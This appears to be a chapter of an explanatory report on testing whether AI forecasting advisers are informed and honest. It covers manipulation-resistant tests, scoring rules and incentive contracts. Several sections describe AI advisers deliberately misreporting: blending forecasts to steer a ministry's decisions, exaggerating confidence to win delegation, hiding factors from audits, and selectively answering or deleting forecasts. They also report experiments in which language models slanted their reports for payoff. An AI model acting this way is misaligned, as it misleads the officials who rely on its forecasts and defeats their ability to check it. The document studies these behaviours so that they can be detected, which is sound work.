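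This test works because an adviser can't express uncertainty about the chance itself, such as thinking it is either 30% or 70%. If the ministry allows such answers, it knows only that the order of the outcomes carries no information, and Sandroni and Shmaya's theorem on finite tests applies. De Finetti proved that such outcomes, which statisticians call exchangeable, behave as if someone drew a coin at random from a bag of biased coins and tossed it forever. The forecaster's theory describes how likely each bias is. For infinite records, Sandroni and Shmaya construct a test that uses only the issued forecasts and the outcomes, and that an uninformed forecaster can't manipulate.

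The test uses the long-run share of events in the infinite record to find the bias q of the coin, and the forecasts to find what the forecaster thinks is in the bag. For example, an opening forecast of 1/2 means the average bias in the bag is 1/2. If the first event happens and the next forecast is 2/3, the forecaster's theory gives two events in a row a chance of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, which must be the average of q². If the second forecast were 1/2 instead, the average of q² would be 1/4, which is possible only if every coin is fair. Each further forecast reveals another such average, and together they determine the contents of the bag. The tester can then treat the whole record as a single draw from the bag and apply a version of the global category test to it.

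With a finite record, the tester can estimate q as precisely as desired, but this is not enough to tell an informed forecaster from an uninformed one. A mixture of several bags is itself a bag, so an uninformed forecaster can always announce the mixture, and the minimax argument still applies.

*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) requires the forecaster to name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An adviser might say that after 100 border incidents it will predict, to within five percentage points, what share of the next 1,000 will turn violent. If the theory is of a kind that can be learned from data, an informed forecaster passes the test and an uninformed one can't manipulate it. The paper also shows that no such test exists if any theory is allowed.

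A ministry rarely knows that its questions satisfy any of these conditions. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) point out that it is very hard to show that an important economic variable follows any of the well-known processes. A tester who knew that the process belonged to a simple family could learn almost everything about it from the data and would have little need for an expert.

### Letting some informed forecasters fail

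The tester can also drop the guarantee that every informed forecaster will pass. In Stewart (2009), *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, the tester starts with beliefs about the process and updates them as outcomes arrive. A test based on likelihoods then separates informed from uninformed forecasters with high probability under the tester's initial beliefs. It fails an informed forecaster when the tester would have learned the true probabilities quickly anyway. That seems acceptable, because a ministry loses little by rejecting an adviser who only confirms what it would soon have worked out itself.

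Feinberg and Lambert (2011), in *Mostly Calibrated*, obtain a similar result with a test based on calibration, which fails informed forecasters only on a category one (topologically small) set of processes. But Sandroni and Shmaya note that most of the families of processes researchers use in models, including Markov processes, are also small in this sense. A guarantee that covers all but a small set of processes might therefore not cover any that a ministry cares about.

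### Limiting the forecaster's computing power

The impossibility theorems show that an uninformed forecaster can pass, but they don't show how long the forecasts would take to compute. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, designed a test that runs quickly but could take an impossibly long computation to fool.

The tester reads the outcomes as a number followed by its prime factors. For instance, the first few outcomes might spell out 15 in binary and the next few 5 and 3. The tester fails a forecaster only if the factors are correct and the forecaster, having seen the number, gave them a probability below 5%. A forecaster with the right probabilities fails less than 5% of the time, because factors it gives less than a 5% chance appear less than 5% of the time.

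An uninformed forecaster could be given any number, so to pass this test it must always give the correct factors a probability of roughly 5% or more. Anyone could then use its forecasts to generate possible factors at random, and would find the correct ones after about 20 attempts on average. A fast uninformed forecaster that could pass would therefore also provide a fast way to factor large numbers. Fortnow and Vohra think such a method is unlikely to exist, and many encryption systems are secure only if it doesn't. They also describe a test that an uninformed forecaster could pass only by solving even harder problems.

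Another of their results favors a tester who has more computing power than the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster is a program that doesn't randomize. The tester runs it in advance and writes down five outcomes in a row, each of which the program gives at most a 50% chance. The program therefore gives the whole sequence a chance of at most 1/32, or about 3%. If the sequence occurs, the tester fails any forecaster who gave it less than a 5% chance. An informed forecaster rarely fails this test, while the program is certain to fail if the sequence occurs. However, there is no reason to expect real events to follow the sequence.

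In *Can theories be tested?*, Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If an efficient algorithm produces the outcomes, an efficient uninformed forecaster can pass, with high probability, every efficient test that informed forecasters are likely to pass.

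The two results are compatible because they cover different sequences of outcomes. In Fortnow and Vohra's theorem, the forecaster has to pass the test on every possible sequence, including one that lists the factors of a number nobody could factor. Chung and colleagues' theorem only requires it to pass when an efficient process generates the outcomes.

In one of Fortnow and Vohra's examples, a process secretly picks two large primes, reveals their product and then reveals the primes. Multiplying the primes is quick, but a forecaster who sees only the product would have to factor it to predict what comes next, which is hard. The theorem of Chung and colleagues probably covers only processes without such secrets, where an efficient program could calculate each probability from the visible record, so it would not apply to this example.

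Fortnow and Vohra go too far in concluding that the impossibility theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms. Defensive forecasting needs little computing power to withstand the continuous betting tests that a ministry might use, and a ministry's questions about wars and elections don't require forecasters to factor large numbers.

### Testing forecasters against each other

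An uninformed forecaster has a much harder time manipulating a test that compares it with an informed one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) prove in *Comparative Testing of Experts* that a simple test can identify which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, to any desired precision, within a fixed number of questions. The test starts with even odds on which forecaster is informed, updates them using the likelihood ratio of the two sets of forecasts, and picks the forecaster with the better final odds. The uninformed forecaster is unlikely to win unless its forecasts are close to the true probabilities on all but a limited number of questions.

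A calibrated adviser that gave every ceasefire the base rate of 30% would soon lose to a rival that correctly gave 60% of them a 10% chance and the rest a 60% chance. The odds in the rival's favor grow by a geometric average of about 16% per ceasefire and reach 20 to 1 after about 20 ceasefires.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why a rival matters. Suppose nature tosses a fair coin to decide whether an event will have a 90% or a 10% chance. A forecaster tested alone can announce the average, 50%, which is the correct probability for anyone who doesn't see the coin. The impossibility proof relies on the forecaster averaging nature's possible plans in this way. But an informed rival sees the coin and announces 90% or 10%, so the forecaster who says 50% will usually lose the comparison.

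*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test called cross-calibration. The test divides the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, and each forecaster picks an interval for each event. The tester then groups the events by the combination of forecasts and checks how often the events in each group happened. If one forecaster says 40% and another says 30% on the same set of questions, the observed frequency can't match both. An informed forecaster passes in the long run whatever the others do. An uninformed forecaster tested alongside an informed one fails for all but a topologically small ("category one") set of the processes that could generate the events.

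Cross-calibration needs a long record. If two advisers' forecasts are each sorted into ten intervals, there are 100 possible combinations, so 50 questions would leave at least half of them with no data. Feinberg and Stewart also note that there may be no fixed limit on the time needed to expose an uninformed forecaster, whereas Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test has such a limit.

Testing forecasters is harder when none of them is informed. A test that picks the better of two forecasters will pick one even if both are guessing. In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, Barreras and Riascos (2016) report that Olszewski and Sandroni published a proof in 2009 that two uninformed experts can independently pass a comparative test, even with infinite data.

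Feinberg and Stewart avoid this outcome with a stricter test, in which the observed frequency must settle inside the interval the forecaster named, not on its boundary. Two uninformed forecasters then can't both pass, except on a category one set of outcome sequences. But the strict test also fails some informed forecasters. If the true chances are 9%, 9.9%, 9.99% and so on, the frequency tends to exactly 10%, which lies just outside the interval an informed forecaster would name.

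The result also assumes that the forecasters randomize independently. If they can coordinate, they can act as a single forecaster and manipulate the test. Two AI advisers built on the same model might produce matching forecasts even without coordinating, and comparing them would then reveal little. A ministry using these tests should therefore look for a rival adviser with different sources and methods.

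### Keeping the test secret

An uninformed forecaster passes a test by knowing it in advance and fitting its forecasts to it. No single method can manipulate every test of the record, so an uninformed forecaster may fail if it doesn't know which test it will face.

A tester could choose the test by lottery and hide which one was drawn. Olszewski and Sandroni construct a lottery in which, whatever method an uninformed forecaster uses, the tester will almost certainly draw a test that the method would fail on some outcome sequences. But they also prove that if the uninformed forecaster knows the lottery's odds, it can find a method that will probably pass on any given sequence.

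Both results are true because the dangerous sequences differ from one test to another. The forecaster would be caught only if events followed a sequence that is dangerous under the test the tester drew. Wars and elections don't depend on which test a ministry draws, so Olszewski and Sandroni give more weight to the second result and conclude that such lotteries can still be manipulated.

Choosing a betting test secretly at random does little to help expose an uninformed adviser. Suppose the ministry secretly picks one of 1,000 published continuous betting strategies at random and rejects the adviser if that strategy turns 1 unit into 20. Each strategy stops betting once it reaches 20. An uninformed adviser who uses defensive forecasting can keep the strategies' total capital from rising above 1,000 units, so at most 50 of them can ever reach 20. The ministry therefore has at most a 5% chance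 of rejecting this adviser, which is the same limit that Ville's inequality places on the chance of rejecting an informed one.

The ministry would do better to keep secret both the whole list of strategies and how it made the list. But then the adviser's vendor can't tell whether the ministry chose the test after seeing the results, so the ministry can give a sealed copy of the test to a third party before the first question resolves. It should also write a new test for each audit, because publishing the results of the old one may reveal how it worked.

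### Offering a contract

A tester can also try to tell informed forecasters from uninformed ones by which contracts they will sign. A contract that penalizes failure on a manipulable test doesn't achieve this, because an uninformed forecaster can be nearly sure of passing. Two later proposals use a different kind of contract, and both can work with a single event.

Barreras and Riascos pay each forecaster according to how much it beats a rival. In a simplified version for a yes-or-no event, the adviser receives the rival's Brier score minus its own, plus a small bonus. An adviser that knows the true probability always expects to receive at least the bonus. An uninformed adviser that thinks the chance could be either 20% or 80% does best in the worst case by saying 50%. If the rival knows the truth, this adviser expects to lose 0.3², or 0.09, so any bonus below 0.09 leaves it with an expected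 loss. (The paper's own formula sets the bonus at twice this limit, which would allow the adviser that says 50% to profit.)

The contract deters an uninformed adviser only if the adviser judges offers by their worst case and thinks its rival might be informed. Barreras and Riascos concede that uninformed experts who give identical forecasts could always collect the bonus.

In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) define expertise as the ability to find things out, rather than already knowing the answer. They cite research on geopolitical forecasting tournaments in which people who revised their forecasts more frequently also looked at more information and became more accurate over time. How often people revised was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts.

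Suppose the ministry wants to know whether a reactor will be late. Everyone agrees that the chance of a delay is either 25% or 75%, depending on the state of the project. Only an informed adviser can carry out a study, which costs 1 and correctly identifies the state three times out of four. The ministry offers the adviser a payment of 9.5. In return, the adviser must name the outcome it considers less likely and pay a penalty of 20 if that outcome occurs.

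An uninformed adviser that thinks the two states are equally likely gives a delay a 50% chance. Whichever outcome it names, it expects

9.5 − 20 × 1/2 = −0.5,

so it turns the contract down. An informed adviser with the same initial belief does the study and names the outcome that the study makes less likely. It pays the penalty if the study is right but the less likely outcome occurs anyway, or if the study is wrong and the more likely outcome occurs. The probability is 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, so the adviser expects

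9.5 − 20 × 3/8 − 1 = +1,

and accepts. The two advisers begin with the same belief about the reactor, but only one signs.

The table gives the results for other initial beliefs. In each row, an informed adviser can choose the better of the two figures, while an uninformed one can only get the figure in the middle column.

| Initial probability of a delay | Expected gain without the study | Expected gain with the study |
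|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 45% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 3.5 | 2.5 |

An informed adviser accepts this contract whatever it believes about the chance of a delay, but so does an uninformed one, unless it puts that chance between 47.5% and 52.5%. The ministry could widen that range to 42.5% to 57.5% by cutting the payment to 8.5, the least that would cover an informed adviser's expected costs at even odds. But an uninformed adviser that is wrongly confident of a delay would still sign.

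Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can attract informed advisers while deterring every uninformed one. An uninformed adviser might simply hold any belief that an informed adviser could reach through research, so if every uninformed adviser expected to lose money, every informed one would too. They also show that if nobody can do research, uninformed advisers will all accept any contract that every informed adviser accepts.

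The ministry also needs to know roughly what research costs and how much it helps. At even odds, the study lowers the chance of a penalty by 1/8, so the penalty has to be more than 8 to make a study that costs 1 worthwhile. If the cost could be any amount, no single contract always works. The set of possible probabilities must also have a gap in it. If the true chance of a delay could be exactly 50%, an informed adviser who was almost sure of this would gain almost nothing from research, so it would turn down any contract that deterred an uninformed adviser with the same belief. The contract still works if an uninformed adviser can do some research, as long as that research helps much less than the informed adviser's. For example, free research that lowers the uninformed adviser's chance of a penalty from 50% to 48% still leaves it with an expected loss of 0.1.

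The calculations assume that advisers are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff. A cautious informed adviser might refuse the contract, since it pays 1 on average but carries a 3/8 chance of losing 11.5.

Whitmeyer and Zhang don't discuss AI, and it isn't clear who would pay the penalty. An AI model has no money of its own, so the vendor would have to sign the contract and pay. A large vendor with many contracts may well be close to risk neutral. But it might also accept a small expected loss for the publicity of advising a government, in which case the ministry could learn nothing from its signature about what the model can find out. The ministry would need to make the penalty large enough to outweigh the value of the publicity, and to check that the vendor gives the model the time and data to do the research.

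## Informed advisers who want a particular decision

An adviser that knows a lot about an event may still have a reason to misstate how likely it is. Its vendor might earn a fee whenever a government approves a project, or its training might have rewarded answers that led people to act. Such an adviser can mislead officials and still pass a calibration test, and the more it knows, the more it can gain by misleading them.

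### Blending forecasts without losing calibration

Suppose a ministry sends an aid convoy to a district whenever its AI adviser gives the local ceasefire at least a 60% chance of lasting the month. Half the ceasefires are strong, with a 90% chance of lasting, and half are weak, with a 10% chance. Only the adviser can tell which is which. If it forecast honestly, the ministry would send convoys to half the districts, but the adviser's vendor earns a fee for each convoy and wants more convoys sent.

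The adviser can say 60% for every strong ceasefire and a random three-fifths of the weak ones, and 10% for the remaining weak ones. The table shows the expected results for 100 ceasefires.

| Forecast | Strong ceasefires | Weak ceasefires | Expected to last | Share that last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 45 + 3 = 48 | 60% |
| 10% | 0 | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet convoys now go to 80% of the districts. If the ministry gains 4 from a convoy when the ceasefire lasts and loses 6 when it collapses, a convoy breaks even at a 60% chance that the ceasefire lasts. With honest forecasts, the 50 convoys bring an average gain of 3 each. With blended forecasts, the 80 convoys bring an average gain of zero, which is no better than sending none.

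Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, prove that blending is the only way an adviser can distort its forecasts and still keep passing a calibration test. In their model, officials take each forecast at face value while the adviser is passing, and failing brings a heavy penalty. In the long run, the forecasts must then be a mean-preserving contraction of the true chances, so the adviser can merge cases with different chances and announce their average, but it can't change the overall average or announce anything more extreme than the truth. In the convoy example, a weak ceasefire gets a convoy only if it is grouped with enough strong ones to keep the average at 60%. Fifty strong ceasefires can be grouped with at most 30 weak ones.

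The proof assumes that the process is stationary and ergodic, so its statistical pattern doesn't change over time and long-run frequencies converge. The adviser's best result is then the same as in Bayesian persuasion, a standard economic model in which a sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. The calibration test replaces that commitment, so nobody has to trust the adviser to keep it.

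An adviser can blend only if it can tell strong ceasefires from weak ones. Otherwise it could stay calibrated only by saying about 50% every time, and the ministry would send no convoys.

An adviser may also prefer to give vague forecasts. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform whose users spend more time on it after an unclear forecast, although precise forecasts help its reputation. The true chance of the market being in its high state is 95% on half the days and 5% on the rest. For some weightings of these two motives, the platform does best by announcing only 85% and 15%. On 95% days it announces 85% eight times out of nine and 15% the ninth time, and on 5% days it does the reverse, which keeps both forecasts calibrated.

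### What a bettor can see

A Skeptic who sees only the convoy adviser's forecasts and the outcomes can't expect to profit, because the events happen as often as the forecasts say. (This assumes that the order of the ceasefires carries no information.)

A Skeptic who can tell strong ceasefires from weak ones gains an average of 0.28 in log capital per ceasefire and reaches a capital of 20 after about 11 ceasefires. If the Skeptic instead relies on reports from the ministry's field staff, who classify ceasefires correctly only 70% of the time, it still reaches 20 after about 78 ceasefires.

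The outcomes sometimes provide this information. On Jain and Perchet's platform, the market stays in the same state from one day to the next 95% of the time. After a day in the high state, the platform's forecasts of another high day average 77%, when the actual frequency is 95%. A Skeptic who knows this pattern needs only about 13 days to detect the error. The test in their model misses it because it groups days only by forecast, but a test on selected days would find it. An adviser can blend safely only if the tester lacks the information that blending hides.

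The Brier score also gets worse, rising from 0.09 with honest convoy forecasts to 0.21 with blended ones. But a ministry that has only seen the 0.21 may conclude that ceasefires are hard to predict, unless a rival adviser does better on the same questions.

Officials could instead ignore the stated numbers and learn from experience which action works best after each message, but this can make them easier to manipulate. In another of Jain and Perchet's examples, the adviser uses two messages consistently for half the game and then swaps their meanings. Officials who choose actions by cumulative results keep reacting to the old meanings for some time, and the adviser's average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.5. If the messages were numerical forecasts, the swap would be easy to detect, because events forecast at 20% would start happening 80% of the time.

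### When one report is both scored and used for approval

The ministry could discourage blending by paying the adviser according to a proper scoring rule. But if the same forecast also decides whether officials approve a project, the adviser has conflicting incentives. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) works out how far these incentives will shift the forecast and what officials can do about it.

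Suppose the adviser believes a project has a chance p of success and reports r. Under the Brier score, misreporting costs it β(r − p)² on average, where β is the weight it puts on accuracy. Approval is worth γ. If a report of r leads to approval with probability a(r), the adviser chooses r to maximize

γa(r) − β(r − p)².

In their main example, officials break even on projects with a 40% chance of success, and γ/β is 0.09. If officials approve every report of at least 40%, an adviser that believes the chance is only 10% loses 0.3² = 0.09 by reporting 40%, which equals the value of approval. Officials therefore end up approving every project with a chance above 10%.

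Officials can correct this by raising the approval threshold to 70%. An adviser with a 40% project, which just breaks even, is then indifferent between telling the truth and claiming 70%, because the exaggeration lowers its expected score by 0.09, exactly what approval is worth to it. An adviser with a worse project does better to report honestly and lose the approval, while one with a better project claims at least 70% and gets it. Lovén and Tarkoma call the report at which exaggerating a break-even project exactly offsets the value of approval the reserve report. If officials set the threshold there, they approve the good projects and reject the bad ones under any strictly proper score, without needing to know how many of each there are.

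A sudden cut-off isn't the only rule that works. The table gives several others for the same example.

| Chance of approval | Does it sort projects correctly? |
|---|---|
| 0 below a report of 70%, 1 from 70% up | Yes |
| Rises along the curve (r − 0.4)²/0.09 between 40% and 70% | Yes |
| Rises in a straight line from 0 at 55% to 1 at 70% | Yes, and no gentler line does |
| Equal to the report | No, because approval rises gradually with no cut-off |
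| Rises along a curve with no corner | Not exactly, but it can come as close as officials like |

If the rule rises too gently, an adviser with a project just above 40% will exaggerate to less than 70%, because the last few points of exaggeration would hurt the adviser more than the extra chance of approval would help. The harm grows with the cube of the shortfall in slope, so it is small when the slope is only slightly too gentle.

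The reserve rule produces correct approvals but inflated numbers. Every project with a chance of success between 40% and 70% gets a report of 70%. If those chances are evenly spread, only 55% of these projects succeed, and the betting test catches the exaggeration when a Skeptic who bets at 55% reaches 20 after about 60 of them. The inflated numbers can harm anyone else who uses them, such as a doctor who reads a triage score.

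Officials also have to know how much approval is worth to the adviser relative to accuracy (γ/β). If this ratio were actually 0.16, a bar at 70% would let through every project above 30%. If it were above 0.36, the penalty for exaggerating from 40% to 100%, no bar would keep out bad projects unless officials also refused some reports of 100%. For an AI system, the ratio depends on how its training weighted the two goals, which a ministry may not know. Charging the adviser exactly γ for each approval would restore honest reports, but Lovén and Tarkoma note that an AI agent with no budget can't pay such a charge.

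### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

An adviser can also have a reason to misreport when it has no stake in the decision. If its forecast affects the event, some forecasts will earn better scores than others simply because they make the outcome easier to predict. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study such "performative" forecasts with the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. When the AI announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

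f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three announcements make themselves true: 10%, 60% and 90%. The table shows the expected Brier score for these and two others.

| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

An AI that optimized only its Brier score would forecast a bank run with 100% probability, and the forecast would very probably cause one. It would have no reason to choose between accurate forecasts of 10% and 90%, even though the bank's customers would prefer 10%.

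Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring forecast is almost never one that makes itself true, under fairly mild conditions. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, calculus gives the size of the error. If each extra point in the forecast adds α points to the true chance, the best report (when it lies strictly between 0 and 1) satisfies

p − f(p) = α(p − 1/2).

With α = 0.2, an adviser might report 90% when the true chance is 82%. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. For yes-or-no events, a specially designed score can make the error as small as desired, but only if its penalties are vastly larger in some parts of the scale than in others. No proper score can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

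A Skeptic can profit from the errors in such forecasts but not from a forecast that becomes true because it was announced. If an adviser announces a 90% chance of a run and the announcement makes the chance 90%, the forecast is correct and will look good in any record.

Developers can remove the incentive by changing how they train the forecaster. They measure how often the event happens under the current forecast, adjust the forecast toward that frequency, and repeat. Under suitable conditions, the forecast settles at a value that matches the frequency it leads to, and the training doesn't favor values that would score better. The result can still be bad, because it can depend on the starting forecast. In the bank example, starting at 50% leads to 10%, but starting at 65% leads to 90%.

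### Forecasts about the option not chosen

Another way to avoid the circularity is to ask for a separate forecast for each option officials might choose. A forecast of rising Covid-19 cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which then makes the forecast wrong. Separate forecasts for cases with and without distancing avoid this problem if the forecasts affect cases only through that choice. However, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that ordinary scores still fail, because nobody scores the forecast for the option that officials reject.

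Their example, which they adapt from Othman and Sandholm, works for a ministry choosing between two mediators. A ceasefire has a 50% chance of lasting under mediator A and a 25% chance under mediator B, and the ministry picks whichever gets the higher forecast. If the adviser is honest, the ministry picks A and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the adviser says 20% for A and 25% for B, the ministry picks B, and the expected score improves to

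0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² ≈ 0.19.

The adviser has halved the chance of peace to get a question that is easier to forecast. The false 20% is never tested against an outcome, and the 25% is correct, so the record is perfectly calibrated and no bet on it is profitable. An adviser whose vendor favored mediator B could use the same method. Boeken and colleagues also prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents such manipulation in general.

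### Remedies and their costs

The ministry can make some of its decisions at random so that every option can be tested. Suppose it picks the option with the lower forecast 5% of the time and divides each score by the probability of the option it picked. A result for the rarely chosen option then counts 20 times over, and on average both forecasts count in full. The honest adviser's expected total is 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, while the false 20% raises it to about 0.53. However, the ministry uses the worse mediator 5% of the time, which loses about one ceasefire for every 80 decisions. A single heavily weighted result can also dominate a short record. Few governments would agree to choose at random on a matter of war, and the method works only if they follow through.

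Alternatively, the ministry can pay the adviser according to how well the decision turns out, such as 1 if the ceasefire lasts and 0 otherwise. The adviser then wants the ministry to pick mediator A. But it earns the same whether it says 50% and 25% or 90% and 10%, so the numbers become unreliable. Boeken and colleagues show that if the ministry knows its options' chances of success differ by at least ten percentage points, it can add a small proper score for the chosen option without changing the choice, though the forecast for the rejected option remains unchecked.

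When many similar cases arise, the tester can estimate how much of an adviser's Brier score comes from the difficulty of the questions and subtract it. This removes the adviser's reward for steering officials toward options with predictable outcomes. The correction needs at least two comparable cases for each option, which a hospital has but a ministry dealing with a single ceasefire does not.

The ministry can also hide some forecasts from the people who decide. Oesterheld and colleagues cite proposals to have an AI predict only situations that it can't influence. A third party could seal a random sample of the forecasts and score the adviser on those alone. The ministry would lose the advice on the sealed questions but learn how accurate the forecasts are when nobody acts on them.

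A different leak occurs when the adviser influences the verdict on its own forecast. After a few minor violations, for example, an official who has read the adviser's arguments may be more inclined to rule that the ceasefire "held". Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes that advice may shape the decision but not the label used to score it. Let ε be the most that a report can change the probabilities of the possible verdicts, L the most that a change of verdict can change the adviser's pay, and D the adviser's interest in the decision itself. Honest advice remains the best choice if honesty is worth more to the adviser than

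D + 2Lε.

Suppose L is 1, honesty is worth 0.15 and D is 0.04. With ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.14 and the adviser stays honest. With ε = 0.08, it is 0.20 and the adviser does not. Increasing all the payments can outweigh D, but it can't restore honesty in the second case, because 2Lε is already 0.16 and grows in proportion to the value of honesty. The practical remedy is to fix the wording and the source of the verdict before the adviser reports, and to keep the report from whoever gives the verdict. However, a precisely worded question may differ slightly from the one officials care about.

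### Choosing which questions to answer, and when

An adviser can mislead by staying silent. Suppose it gives every strong ceasefire a 90% chance of holding and declines to answer about the weak ones. Each forecast it issues matches the real chance, so a Skeptic who bets only on those forecasts gains nothing. But officials who treat a refusal as uninformative will assume the average chance of 50% for ceasefires whose real chance is 10%.

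The ministry can catch this by recording the outcomes of the questions the adviser declined to answer. If it treats each refusal as a forecast of 50%, a Skeptic who bets as if the probability were 10% multiplies its starting capital by 20 after about eight refusals.

An adviser can also improve its Brier score by answering only easy questions, or by waiting until the day before a deadline, when most of the uncertainty has gone. These forecasts may all be correct but are of little use. Comparing the adviser with a rival that answers the same questions on the same dates reveals the problem, because the rival will score just as well. A fixed list of questions and dates prevents the adviser from choosing when and what to forecast.

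Withdrawing forecasts later is more serious because it invalidates the test. If a vendor gives 67% to events that happen half the time, then quietly deletes half of its forecasts for events that didn't happen, the remaining record looks perfectly calibrated.

Sometimes the user's decision determines whether a forecast can be checked. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model a user who decides, based on an AI agent's reported confidence, whether to pay the agent to do a task or do it without help. The user sees whether the agent would have succeeded only after handing over the task, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence and being rejected. The agent may also exaggerate its confidence, because once hired it is paid whether or not it succeeds. They prove that consistently honest reporting is never an equilibrium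 of their game. If the user trusted every report, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck, so the agent could bluff without harming its reputation.

### Experiments with language models

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it how likely it actually was to succeed, so any false report came from the incentives rather than ignorance. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It also exaggerated on real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy. Calculations based on its behavior in the game show that the exaggeration would destroy 68% of the gains from delegating. Even a user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated couldn't recover 71% of this loss, because the reports no longer contain the necessary information.

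Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, found a much more transparent kind of exaggeration. A model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver who tried to guess it. The model's instructions gave it a higher payoff if the guess was too high by a set amount, from 0 to 0.12. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and logged 39,569 messages.

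Theory predicts that such a sender will reveal only a rough range. Instead, the models usually reported the true number plus the set amount. When the set amount was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximize their payoff, rather than to be honest, made almost no difference. A receiver could undo the exaggeration by subtracting a constant, and in a series of probability forecasts a constant shift would show up as miscalibration. If an adviser said 62% for events with a 50% chance, Skeptic would need about 100 forecasts to detect the shift.

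The two experiments may differ partly because of the reports available to the advisers. Arghal and colleagues' agent could report only high or low confidence, so exaggerating meant giving some good and bad cases the same report. A model that can name any number can exaggerate while still giving different cases different numbers. The models in *Truthful AI Advisors* could also be vaguer when prompted. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory predicted, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the others almost never did. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) likewise found that larger models disclosed information in ways closer to what Bayesian persuasion predicts.

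Models respond most strongly when the incentive is explicit. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models' reports of the factors behind their answers, not probabilities. When researchers listed the expected payoff of each possible report, models overwhelmingly hid factors if the audit depended on what they reported, and told the truth if it did not. They told the truth much less often when they had to work out the best report from a description of the audit. In *Resist and Update* (2026), pressure made two small Qwen2.5 models change their answers 77% and 91% of the time, while comparable style changes had no effect.

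Other evidence points the other way. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that the models' stated confidence barely changed. The models also failed to decline questions when the penalty made declining the better choice. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) let models accept or refuse contracts for tasks. The models chose sensibly given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After failing half of their earlier tasks, they still predicted success more than half the time. Some became more profitable, mainly by accepting fewer contracts rather than by judging much better which tasks they could do. An adviser like these would answer too many questions because it was overconfident, and an ordinary betting test can detect overconfidence.

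These experiments show that models can slant their reports when they have incentives to, but not how often deployed advisers do, because none had a model forecast wars or elections for officials who would act on the answer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a vendor can't guarantee its model is honest with any training method based only on feedback about the model's behavior, even if all the feedback is correct. A model that reports its beliefs and a model that predicts what its evaluators will accept can behave identically in training, then give different answers to questions the evaluators can't check, including the true chance of a one-off event.

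## What the records of AI forecasters show

Several organizations publish AI systems' forecasts of wars, elections and economic figures alongside the outcomes. In two long-running comparisons, the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters. There is much weaker evidence that AI forecasts improve on market prices.

### ForecastBench and the parity finding

The Forecasting Research Institute tests AI systems on ForecastBench, a benchmark with 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025), half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data series. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its average for the past year. The other half are market questions from prediction sites such as Polymarket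 and Metaculus. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by the end of September 2025. Market questions are closer to what a ministry would ask.

Systems on the main leaderboard can use search engines and other tools. With each market question, they also receive the market's price from about ten days before the deadline.

The human benchmark comes from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Thirty-nine of them answered one set of questions in July 2024. The AI systems tested since then have answered different questions, so the Institute adjusts every score for difficulty. For a market question with forecast p, outcome y and market price m on the day the forecasts were due, the adjusted score is

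(p − y)² − (m − y)².

A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an online essay that reanalyzes ForecastBench's data, reports that the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that have resolved. The market's Brier score was 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173.

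Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them. Suppose system A does 0.05 worse than the superforecasters on questions both answered, and a newer system B does 0.06 better than A on later questions. The method then puts B ahead of the superforecasters by 0.01, even though B and the superforecasters had no questions in common. This works only if A's skill stays the same, so the Institute leaves out models whose training data ended more than a year earlier.

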